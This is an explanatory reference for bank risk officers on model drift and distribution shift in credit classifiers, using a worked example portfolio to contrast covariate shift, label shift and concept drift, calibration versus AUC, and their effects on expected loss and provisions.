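# Model drift, distribution shift and adversarial robustness in deployed classifiers: a reference for risk officers

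## What a deployed classifier assumes about its data

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to estimate which borrowers will default, insurers to flag suspicious claims, and card issuers to decide which payments to block. Developers build a classifier from past cases with known outcomes and test it on other past cases. The institution then deploys it on new cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

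The cases a classifier receives may change after deployment, for example because a recession arrives, a lender opens a new sales channel, or a data supplier redefines a field. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and model drift is the decline in performance that often follows. Distribution shift can happen without anyone intending harm, but a person may also study the model and deliberately craft an input that makes it err. A model that allows this has an adversarial vulnerability. In both cases, the test results that persuaded the institution to adopt the model no longer describe how it behaves.

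### From inputs to a decision

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses X for the information a model has about a case and Y for the outcome it has to predict. For a loan, X might include the borrower's income, existing debts and payment history, while Y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. Y therefore depends on how default is defined. Under the minimum requirements in the *IRB approach* of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, a borrower is in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely or when a material payment is more than 90 days late.

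Most classifiers in finance produce a score rather than a yes or no. The score rises with the estimated risk, and ideally it is a probability, so that 0.06 means a 6% chance of default. The bank turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold, lending to applicants who score below it and declining those who score above it.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost, which varies with the user. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where a false call-out of the fire brigade costs 2,000. The alarm should ring once the probability of fire passes about 0.07%. In a house worth 10 million, the same sensor should trigger the alarm at about 0.02%. Similarly, suppose a loan of 10,000 euros earns the bank 400 euros if the borrower repays and costs it 5,000 if the borrower defaults. The bank breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies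 400(1 − p) = 5,000p, which gives about 7.4%. This threshold only makes sense if a score of 7.4% corresponds to a 7.4% chance of default.

### The example portfolio

One invented portfolio will serve for all the calculations. A bank holds 100,000 unsecured loans of 10,000 euros each, 1 billion euros in total. Its classifier sorts borrowers into two groups. Group A contains 80% of them, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. Group B contains the other 20%, with a 6% chance. In an average year the portfolio looks like this:

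| | Default | No default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 (0.8%) | 79,200 (79.2%) | 80,000 (80%) |
| Group B | 1,200 (1.2%) | 18,800 (18.8%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Total | 2,000 (2%) | 98,000 (98%) | 100,000 (100%) |

The four percentages in the body of the table are the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, written P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and outcome. It fits in four cells because X and Y each have only two values here. A real credit model may use hundreds of variables, too many for anyone to write the joint distribution down, but the same definition applies. Other quantities can be calculated from the joint distribution. For example, Group B's default probability is 1.2% divided by 20%, or 6%.

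### The assumption behind a validation figure

Before deployment, a developer sets aside some past cases for validation, trains the model on the rest and measures its error on the validation cases. To relate this validation error to future error, Seldin assumes that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one "unknown, but fixed distribution" P(X,Y). Under this assumption, swapping a validation case for a future case would not change the model, which learned from neither, or the expected error, because both cases come from the same distribution. The validation error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the future error.

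Under distribution shift, future cases come from a different joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y), than the validation data did. The validation figure still correctly describes the old population, but it may be a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on the new one.

More data does not help with this. Suppose the bank validates its model on 10,000 loans with a true default rate of 2%. If defaults are independent, the observed rate will fall between about 1.7% and 2.3% in 95% of samples by chance alone. A sample of a million loans would make that range far narrower, but the bank would still learn almost nothing about a population with a different default rate, and the narrow range might make it overconfident.

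A validation figure can also overstate performance from the start. Seldin points out that calling some data a "test set" does not make the results on it unbiased. If a developer tries twenty models on the same test set and keeps the best, part of that model's advantage is luck that will not recur in use. Some apparent drift in the first months after launch may therefore be due to an inflated starting figure.

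Developers can get some protection by training on earlier loans and validating on later ones. This shows how the model performed after one past change, but the next change may be of a different kind.

### Discrimination and calibration

The Basel Committee asks whether a bank can "rank order and quantify risk", and a credit model needs to do both. Discrimination is how well the model ranks borrowers, and calibration is how closely its probabilities match the default rates that follow. A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse.

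The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is easiest to understand through pairs. Take every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, and ask which of the two had the riskier score. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) gives the formula

AUC = (C + ½T) / (C + D + T)

where C counts the pairs in the right order, D the pairs in the wrong order and T the ties. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no ranking power. Credit departments often report the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and carries the same information.

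The example portfolio has 2,000 × 98,000 = 196 million such pairs. About 95.0 million are in the right order, with the defaulter in group B and the other borrower in group A. Another 15.0 million are in the reverse order, and 85.9 million are ties because both borrowers are in the same group. The AUC is therefore 0.704 and the Gini about 0.41.

Calibration is assessed on groups of people rather than pairs. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) defines a model as well calibrated if, among the people it assigns a given probability of default, that percentage defaults on average. The example model meets this definition, since it assigns group B a 6% probability of default and 6% of group B defaults.

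A model can have either property without the other. One that assigned 2% to every borrower in the portfolio would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that gives every future defaulter slightly over 50% and everyone else slightly under, so it ranks borrowers perfectly even though each probability is off by almost 50 percentage points.

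If each group's default rate in the example portfolio doubles in a bad year, the model will keep issuing the old probabilities because it has no information about the change.

| | Predicted default rate | Rate in an average year | Rate in the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Group B | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Whole portfolio | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| AUC | | 0.704 | 0.708 |

Group B is still six times as risky as group A, so the model still ranks the groups correctly, and the AUC even rises slightly. But the predicted probabilities are now half the actual default rates. Under the earlier cost assumptions, the average group B loan earned the bank 76 euros at a 6% default rate but loses 248 euros at 12%. The bank keeps approving these loans because the model still scores them at 6%, which is below the threshold. A monitoring report that tracked only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

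Real loans have produced much the same pattern. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on loans that the American platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years. The models ranked borrowers by risk no worse than before. The AUC of the logistic regression, for example, was 0.637 on 2013 loans held back from training and 0.653 on the 2016 loans. But across ten equal-sized bins of borrowers, predicted and observed default rates in 2016 differed by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Raising all of a model's predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale cut this gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

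The researchers chose the constant using the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had while making the loans. They also could not establish why the default rate rose. Borrowers may have become riskier, but the dataset includes only loans with a final status, so the increase may partly reflect which of the newer loans had finished in time to be included. The result is good evidence that AUC can stay steady while the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, but it is only weak evidence of what happened to LendingClub's borrowers.

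Poor calibration and poor ranking need different repairs. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing adjustment cannot change it, as the proof in *proxymate* (2026) shows. (An adjustment that merges different scores into ties can change it slightly.) Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities of a model that still ranks well, but a model that no longer does needs new inputs, retraining or replacement. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) likewise treats calibration as fixable and discrimination as the harder problem. However, someone has to notice the miscalibration before it can be fixed. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical models after deployment in hospitals and found that calibration worsened while the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods.

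### From probabilities to euros

Calibration is especially important in banking because banks use the predicted probabilities to calculate money amounts. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines the basic terms. The probability of default (PD) is the percentage of borrowers that default in a year. Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when a borrower defaults, and loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank loses. Expected loss is the product of the three.

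With an LGD of 50%, the example portfolio has an expected loss of 2% × 50% × 1 billion = 10 million euros a year. Group A accounts for 4 million of this and group B for 6 million, although group B is only a fifth of the lending. In the bad year the expected loss is 20 million, but the model's estimate is still 10 million.

Provisions are the amounts a bank sets aside in its accounts for expected credit losses. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans, a bank provides for defaults possible within the next twelve months, or over a loan's whole life once its credit risk has risen significantly, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning* (2017). If credit risk hasn't risen significantly on any of the example loans, the provision is roughly the 10 million euros of expected loss.

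Required capital is the funding, chiefly shareholders' money, that a bank must hold under regulation to absorb losses above the expected level. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks with supervisory approval may calculate it from their own estimates of PD and, in some cases, LGD. This makes the classifier's calibration a regulatory matter as well as a commercial one.

A bank that knows its expected loss still needs capital, because borrowers share an economy and tend to get into trouble together. If they defaulted independently, the bank would need hardly any. In nineteen years out of twenty, the number of defaults in the example portfolio would stay within about 90 of 2,000, and the loss within about half a million euros of the expected 10 million. Actual losses vary far more. A year with 4,000 defaults could be a bad year for a portfolio whose long-run PD is still 2%, which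 is what capital is for. It could also mean that the PD has changed permanently, in which case the estimate and everything the bank computes from it are wrong. One year of data will often not be enough to show which has happened.

### What the risk officer adds

Model risk is the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on a model's output. This definition follows the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the American banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026. The agencies note that even a sound and accurate model can carry high model risk if someone misapplies it. The example classifier might work very well for personal loans but lead to harmful decisions if a colleague uses it to score small businesses.

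Good developers rigorously test whether a model predicts well on the available data, but the risk officer has to ask whether those data still resemble the bank's borrowers, how much money depends on the answer, and what the bank will do if they don't. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have enough independence to disagree and enough standing to get something changed. It runs from development through monitoring and includes comparing predictions with outcomes. It may lead the bank to recalibrate the model, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a documented adjustment to the output made outside the model.

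Who does this work varies between banks. The Basel Committee requires a credit risk control unit that is independent of the staff who originate loans, though the same unit takes part in developing the models. The Federal Reserve puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure. In either case, it matters that somebody other than the model's author keeps checking the assumption on which its validation rested. For the example portfolio, that means checking whether group B is still a fifth of the borrowers, and whether the two groups still default at 1% and 6%.

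## Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Group B's share of the example portfolio and the default rates of the two groups can change independently. The bank may attract more group B borrowers who default as often as before, or it may keep the same mix of borrowers while one group starts to default more often. Researchers name these changes separately because a model can keep working well under one and fail under another.

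### Two ways to split the joint distribution

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes equals either of two products:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, we can calculate the share of borrowers in a portfolio who are in group B and default in two ways. Starting from the inputs, we multiply the 20% of borrowers who are in group B by the 6% of that group who default, which gives 1.2%. Starting from the outcomes, we multiply the 2% of borrowers who default by the 60% of defaulters who are in group B, which also gives 1.2%.

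In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(X), changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, so the share of defaulters rises or falls, but they look like past defaulters. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so borrowers with the same inputs become more or less likely to default.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). In its opening chapter, Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for someone who smokes a given amount. For label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, the example is a change in the proportion of spam reaching a spam filter.

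The book left out concept drift, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) added in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They also tried to settle the definitions, after finding one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of the usual meaning. They defined covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

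In finance, it is often debatable whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. High debt may cause a default, but missed payments are more like a symptom of trouble that has already begun. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat card fraud as a case where behaviour determines the label, though a thief holding the card could equally be seen as the cause of the unusual purchases. Considering the causal direction helps in choosing a starting assumption, but it is rarely enough to establish which shift has occurred.

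They also reserved concept drift for cases where P(X) stays fixed, and considered simultaneous changes in both factors too hard to solve. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, count any change in P(Y|X) as concept drift, whether or not P(X) also changes. This broader definition suits a bank better because its mix of customers often changes. By this definition, label shift is usually a form of concept drift. It still deserves its own name because it changes all the probabilities in a regular pattern, which a bank can correct if it knows the new default rate.

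### Shift as a cause, drift as an effect

Writing about credit classifiers, Adams, Tasoulis and colleagues (2010) distinguished the cause, a population that changes over time, from the effect, a decline in performance as the classifier ages.

Common usage is much looser. NannyML, a vendor of monitoring software, uses "data drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, use it for all three kinds of shift. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses "label drift" for any change in the default rate, whatever the reason. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" and list several other meanings the phrase has had. When a vendor's dashboard or a supervisor's letter uses the term "drift", a risk officer should therefore find out whether it refers to a change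 in the inputs, the outcomes or the model's performance.

### One default rate, three causes

Suppose the default rate in the example portfolio rises from 2% to 3%. Any of the three shifts could produce this.

**Covariate shift.** The bank opens a new sales channel, and the mix of the two groups changes from 80/20 to 60/40. Each group's default rate stays the same, so the overall rate is 60% × 1% + 40% × 6% = 3%. The model still predicts 1% and 6% for the two groups, so its average prediction also rises to 3%.

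**Concept drift.** The mix stays at 80/20, but group B's default rate rises to 11%, perhaps because a large employer closes. The overall default rate is 80% × 1% + 20% × 11% = 3%. The inputs look the same as last year, so the model still predicts 2%.

**Label shift.** Defaults become more common, but group B still accounts for 60% of defaulters and 19.2% of borrowers who repay (originally 18,800 of 98,000). If 3,000 of 100,000 loans default, group B contains 1,800 defaulters and about 18,608 borrowers who repay. It makes up 20.4% of the portfolio and has a default rate of 8.8%. Group A has 1,200 defaulters among about 79,592 borrowers, a rate of 1.5%. The model predicts an overall default rate of 2.02% (79.6% × 1% + 20.4% × 6%), below the actual rate of 3%.

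| | Average year | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20.4% |
| Group A default rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Group B default rate | 6% | 6% | 11% | 8.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Predicted default rate | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2.02% |
| Actual expected loss (euros) | 10 million | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
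| Model's expected loss (euros) | 10 million | 15 million | 10 million | 10.1 million |
| AUC | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.704 |
| Average result per group B loan (euros) | +76 | +76 | −194 | −76 |

The bank loses the same amount in all three cases, but under covariate shift the model is still correct. The bank's lending changed, and the model's risk estimates rose immediately to match. Management may find a 3% default rate too high, but rebuilding the model would not lower it.

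The right response also depends on the type of shift. The last row uses the earlier cost assumptions, under which the whole portfolio earns 23.8 million euros in each of the three cases. If the bank stopped lending to group B, its earnings would fall to 20.8 million under covariate shift but rise to 27.7 million under concept drift. A manager who saw only the 3% default rate couldn't tell whether earnings would rise or fall.

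In the concept drift case the AUC actually improves, because defaults become more concentrated in the group that the model already ranks as riskier.

### Why the new default rate is not enough

A bank often has an estimate of the new default rate before it knows which individual borrowers will default. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, asks how it should adjust its model in that situation. Under label shift there is an exact answer. If the default rate moves from p to q, a borrower whose old probability was d has the new probability

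(q/p) × d / [(q/p) × d + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − d)]

With p = 2%, q = 3% and d = 6%, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.930), or 8.8%, as in the table. It multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, here about 1.52. Tasche notes that credit risk practitioners like the formula, partly because it cannot produce a probability above 100%.

The formula can give wrong predictions when the shift is of another kind. If the bank applied it after the covariate shift, a correct model would become inaccurate, with an average prediction of 60% × 1.5% + 40% × 8.8%, or about 4.4%, when the true rate is 3%. After the concept drift, the formula would produce an average of 2.97%, which looks accurate, but it would predict 8.8% for group B, where the true rate is 11%, and 1.5% for group A, where the true rate is 1%.

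Tasche points out that, in general, the new default rate does not determine the new probabilities. With an 80/20 mix and a 3% default rate, the two groups could default at 1% and 11%, at 1.5% and 9%, or at 2.25% and 6%. In a constructed example with 17 rating grades, Tasche raised the default rate from 1% to 5% and compared eight recalibration methods. Seven matched the 5% almost exactly, but their probabilities implied AUCs ranging from about 0.80 to 0.95. The eighth, the label shift formula, gave 6% because label shift could not have produced that mix of inputs.

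To choose among the solutions, Tasche suggests keeping the AUC at its old value, because a change in the default rate does not by itself alter the AUC. This choice also tends to avoid understating capital. It is a reasonable starting point, but the AUC moved from 0.704 to 0.775 in the concept drift case above, so a bank that adopts this rule is assuming that its borrowers have not changed in a way that would alter the AUC.

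A bank can rule out some explanations by checking the inputs. Label shift from 2% to 3% would raise group B's share from 20% to 20.4%, so a bank that finds 40% knows that label shift alone doesn't explain the change. But telling 20.4% from 20% takes a lot of data. In 95% of samples of 1,000 new loans, chance alone moves the share by up to 2.5 percentage points either way.

The LendingClub results are consistent with label shift. Raising the log-odds of every prediction by a constant removed most of the calibration gap, and this adjustment has the same form as the label shift formula. Shoeibi and colleagues also found that models trained on 2016 loans ranked other 2016 loans little better than the models from 2013 did, which is evidence against a large change in how the inputs relate to default. To check how large a change their tests could detect, they altered 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the labels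 by a fixed rule. The tests detected only the larger alterations, so they may have missed a subtler concept drift.

### When covariate shift does harm

Tasche calls covariate shift "rather benign", and it was in the example, but the model there has the correct probability for each group. Statisticians call a model well specified if it can represent the true P(Y|X), and misspecified otherwise. For well-specified models, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that the ordinary fitting method, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, has the best worst-case performance even if the inputs later shift.

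A misspecified model's errors cancel out across the training population but may not cancel out in another. In a small example from Forrest and Djurovic, a scorecard adds up points for two characteristics but cannot represent any interaction between them. It was fitted to 3,300 borrowers, of whom 132 defaulted, and it predicted 132 defaults in total. But in one segment of 100 borrowers, it predicted 0.06 defaults and 5 occurred.

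Now suppose a pure covariate shift in which this segment grows from 100 to 1,000 borrowers, its default rate stays at 5%, and nothing else changes. The segment produces 50 defaults, and total defaults rise to 177. The scorecard still predicts about 133 defaults overall, with fewer than one in this segment. In the totals alone, this looks exactly like concept drift.

Growth in a segment that the scorecard describes well might do no harm. In one of Forrest and Djurovic's scenarios, such a segment grew sixfold. The population stability index, a common measure of change in inputs, was very high, yet refitting the scorecard barely changed its points. In another scenario, the index was close to zero but the points changed drastically, because defaults had jumped in the segment that the scorecard described badly.

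One remedy is to refit the model with more weight on the kinds of borrower that have become common, as Shimodaira proposed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). When the model is misspecified and data are plentiful, the best weight for each training case is the ratio of its frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old one. In the example, the segment's share rises from 3% to 24%, so each of its borrowers gets a weight of about 8. The refitted scorecard would depend heavily on only five defaults. In a later chapter of the 2009 book, Kanamori and Shimodaira acknowledge that weighting makes estimates more variable when data are limited.

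Storkey objects that weighting makes an overly simple model fit one region better without fixing the model, when a richer one could fit everywhere. The objection seems right for this scorecard, which needs only one extra term for the combination. A richer model helps less with borrowers unlike any in the training data. Even being well specified guarantees little in practice for these borrowers, because the data don't determine the model's predictions for them.

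### Omitted variables

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on which inputs the model has. Suppose 80% of group B have permanent jobs and default at 4%, while the other 20% have temporary contracts and default at 14%. Group B's overall default rate is then 6%. If the share on temporary contracts rises to 70% and the default rate for each contract type stays the same, the overall rate rises to 30% × 4% + 70% × 14% = 11%. This is covariate shift if contract type is one of the model's inputs, and concept drift if the model only knows that the applicant is in group B.

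This is the concept drift case from the table, although nobody with a given type of contract became any riskier. It is concept drift because the example model doesn't include contract type. If it did, the same change would have been covariate shift, and the model would have predicted the 3% correctly.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change in an unobserved variable can produce different types of shift. If the variable affects the outcome only through the recorded inputs, the change produces covariate shift. If it affects the inputs only through the outcome, the change produces label shift. If it affects both directly, covariate shift, label shift and concept drift can all occur at once. Employment conditions are probably of this last type, because they influence both a borrower's recorded income and the chance of default.

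According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data because of missing variables, while changes in P(X) dominate in image recognition because people label the same picture the same way everywhere. A bank that finds concept drift should therefore look for a missing variable before it concludes that borrowers behave differently. Reddy and colleagues found that adding variables that carry information about the missing one improves predictions in new settings, even if the added variables do not cause the outcome.

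### Changed labels and broken data feeds

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes concept drift that arises because the definition of the label changes. The bank's recorded default rates can change in this way even if its borrowers stay the same. Suppose the bank widens its definition of default to include borrowers who fall 60 days behind, and this adds 400 borrowers in each group who later catch up. Group A's recorded default rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, group B's from 6% to 8%, and the portfolio's from 2% to 2.8%.

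If the 800 additional defaulters eventually repay in full, the bank still loses 10 million euros. That loss is spread over more defaults, so the LGD drops from 50% to about 36%. A bank that updated its PDs but kept the old LGD would report an expected loss of 14 million euros, which is 4 million too much.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the term "supervision drift" for a change in the relationship between the inputs and a proxy label, a recorded signal that stands in for the thing of interest. Recorded default is a proxy. It depends on the borrower's ability to pay, but also on the legal definition, how collections staff grant extensions, and when the bank writes a loan off. Outcome data alone cannot show whether the borrowers or the recording changed, so the bank needs a dated log of changes in definitions and collection practice.

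A fault in the inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose a credit bureau's feed breaks and reports zero missed payments for half of group B. The model then places these 10,000 borrowers in group A. Its predicted default rate falls to 90% × 1% + 10% × 6% = 1.5%, and its expected loss to 7.5 million euros. The portfolio seems safer, but actual defaults stay at 2%. Storkey calls this domain shift, where the way borrowers' characteristics are recorded changes but the borrowers themselves do not. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed in the recorded data, since more borrowers are recorded as group A and those borrowers now default at about 1.6% instead of 1%.

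The fault is less dangerous if the feed marks missing values. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that a change in the amount of missing data is only covariate shift, provided that the model receives these markers and that values go missing either at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded inputs. For example, if the feed failed for a random tenth of all borrowers, those borrowers would default at the portfolio average of 2%, and a model trained on such cases could predict that rate. The condition fails in the example above, where only group B lost its data.

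### Outcomes only for approved applicants

A lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two ways to view a rejected applicant's outcome, either as existing but hidden or as undefined because there was no loan to repay. Either way, the training data describe the approved borrowers, while the model has to score every applicant.

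The missing part can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. Of these, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of the loans defaulted, a default rate of 16%. From the data alone, the rate for all applicants could have been anywhere between 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 89%, if none had. The inputs are not fully comparable either, because the credit department may have reduced the loan amount recorded for an approved applicant, while the amount for a rejected applicant is the one requested.

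The effect on a model depends on how the lender chose its borrowers. Suppose group B's 6% default rate comes from 20,000 borrowers whom branch staff picked from 40,000 applicants. If staff picked at random, or by characteristics that the model also uses, approved and rejected applicants with the same inputs are equally risky. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show that such selection can produce only covariate shift, which the lender can correct by weighting.

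But suppose staff interviewed the applicants and turned away those who seemed unreliable, who would have defaulted at a rate of 12%. When the bank moves its lending online and drops the interviews, it approves all 40,000, and group B's default rate rises to 9%. The applicants are the same as before. The rate rose because the bank removed a filter it had never recorded, but the change appears to be concept drift.

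Lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default. It concludes that the data do not identify the bias that reject inference is supposed to correct. Weighting also fails when a rule rejects every applicant of a certain kind, because no approved borrowers resemble them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) estimates outcomes for such applicants with logistic regression, which can extrapolate beyond the values it was trained on, unlike models built from decision trees. This extrapolation assumes that the pattern among approved borrowers continues. A bank could test that assumption directly by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

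### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

The same shift can arrive at different speeds. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden change, as when a factory replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, from incremental change, as when a sensor slowly wears out. They call a change "gradual" when the old and new patterns alternate before the new one takes over. Patterns can also recur, as in fashion. A single odd observation is an outlier, and a model should not adapt to it.

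A bank's data may change abruptly when the bank opens a sales channel or a supplier redefines a field, or slowly when living costs outpace wages. Applications before Christmas may differ from those in March every year. Adams (2023), in *Temporally Adaptive Classification in Consumer Banking Applications*, explains that lenders usually respond by training on a window of recent data, on the reasonable assumption that it is more representative than old data.

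How well retraining on recent data works depends on the pattern of drift. Suppose group B's default rate climbs from 6% to 11% in equal steps over 20 months, and the bank retrains every month on the latest twelve months of data. Even if the bank learned each outcome immediately, its estimate would trail the true rate by about 1.4 percentage points once the window contained only months in which the rate was rising. If the rate instead jumped to 11% in a single month and stayed there, the estimate would start almost 5 points too low but catch up completely within a year. With a seasonal pattern, a short window can be worse than a long one, because autumn training data may contain nothing like the coming spring.

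## Why deployed models drift, and how much performance they lose

A bank often knows about a change, such as a new sales channel, a new data supplier or a rise in unemployment, before it knows how that change has affected its model. Each of these changes tends to produce a particular kind of shift, so knowing the cause helps a risk officer judge whether the model's probabilities are still right.

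### Economic change

A recession usually produces concept drift, because most inputs to a credit model describe the borrower rather than the economy. When jobs become scarce, a borrower becomes more likely to default even if their income and payment record have not changed. The recorded inputs worsen as borrowers use up their credit lines and miss payments, but only after their financial trouble has begun.

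In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million mortgages and noted that default rates changed tenfold during the 2008 housing crisis.

Adding economic data to a model as a remedy for drift can make its performance worse. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained models on American mortgages from the boom and tested them on mortgages from the crisis. Default rates differed sevenfold between the two periods. Adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs made the models worse at ranking the crisis loans, probably because the boom years contained few examples of a weak economy to learn from.

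The same two series helped when Tan used them to adjust the weight of past exposures in the part of the model that summarises a borrower's history. On loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, this raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013. Tan attributes the gain to putting loans from different periods on a common scale. Recalibration could not have done this in time, because it needs crisis outcomes that do not exist when the crisis begins. But the gain is small, and economic inputs alone are unlikely to protect a model trained only on good years.

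### New products, sales channels and lending rules

A new product or sales channel mainly changes the mix of borrowers, which is covariate shift. The mix can change quickly. Upstart, an American lending platform, reports in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that its car and home lending each grew fivefold in a year.

The change becomes concept drift if the new customers differ in a way that the inputs do not record, as with the missing contract type earlier. For example, a price-comparison website may bring applicants whose incomes and debts look like those of branch customers, although another lender has turned some of them down.

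A stricter lending policy is also a covariate shift if it selects borrowers only by characteristics that the model uses. It can lower a model's measured performance even when the predictions are still correct. Suppose the bank in the example keeps lending to all 80,000 group A borrowers but approves only 2,000 from group B, chosen at random. Group A still defaults at 1% and group B at 6%, so every predicted probability is correct. But the portfolio now has 800 defaults in group A and only 120 in group B, and the AUC drops from 0.704 to 0.554. It drops because the AUC covers only approved borrowers, and the bank has turned away most of group B, whom the model could easily distinguish from group A.

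Other policy changes affect the risk itself. If the bank starts offering larger or longer loans, the same borrower may become more likely to default, and a model that doesn't include loan size and length among its inputs will undergo concept drift.

### Altered data pipelines

Suppose a data supplier starts to report income after tax instead of before tax, so the model places 20,000 group A borrowers in group B. The recorded mix changes from 80/20 to 60/40, the predicted default rate rises from 2% to 3%, and the model's expected loss rises from 10 million to 15 million euros. The model was right when the new sales channel produced these same figures, but here it is wrong because the borrowers have not changed and still default at 2%.

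No statistic calculated from the inputs or scores can distinguish the two cases. Default outcomes will eventually distinguish them, because the recorded group B now defaults at 3.5% instead of 6%, but calling the supplier would be quicker.

Outcome data can mislead even if nobody has altered them, because defaults take time to happen. Suppose the bank extracts data when only 40% of a year's defaults have occurred. It records a default rate of 0.8% instead of 2%, so recent borrowers seem much safer than earlier ones. A model trained on these data would put the expected loss at 4 million euros instead of 10 million.

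Yin and colleagues found errors about this large. Classifiers trained on such incomplete outcomes underestimated the default rates of the six most recent years of mortgages by a median of 59% to 66%. More data did not solve the problem. The researchers proved that, with enough data, several common methods for detecting drift, or for choosing how much recent data to train on, keep only the youngest loans, even when nothing has changed. These methods correctly find that the youngest loans differ from the rest, but the difference is due to their age.

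The bank can correct for this by dividing the recorded rate by the share of defaults that normally occur by that age, here 0.8% / 0.4 = 2%. In the study, such corrections cut the classifiers' error by more than half for mortgages after 2012, but only by 18% to 42% during the 2006–2012 crisis.

The correction assumes that defaults arrive at the usual speed. If a recession brings them forward, so that 60% have already occurred instead of the usual 40%, the correction gives 1.2% / 0.4 = 3%, and the bank sees a false increase. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the final default rate is 10% lower than before, but the correction shows it as 7% higher because the defaults arrived faster.

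### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes repayment harder. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcome they are meant to forecast. If a lender ignores this effect, it looks like ordinary distribution shift. In this example, the shift is concept drift, because borrowers with the same inputs become more likely to default.

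Suppose, for example, that group B's true default rate is 3% plus half of whatever rate the model predicts. If the model predicts 2%, the bank offers low interest rates and 4% of the group defaults. After retraining on that outcome, the model predicts 4%, the bank raises its interest rate, and 5% default. Further rounds of retraining lead to default rates of 5.5%, 5.75% and so on, approaching 6%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

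The 6% in the example portfolio could have arisen this way. Validation would show a perfectly calibrated model, even though the bank's own pricing would have caused half of group B's defaults.

The mathematics distinguishes a model that agrees with the outcomes it causes from one that causes outcomes it can predict well. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when the bank uses model θ. The performative risk of θ is its average error on those cases:

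PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z drawn from D(θ)

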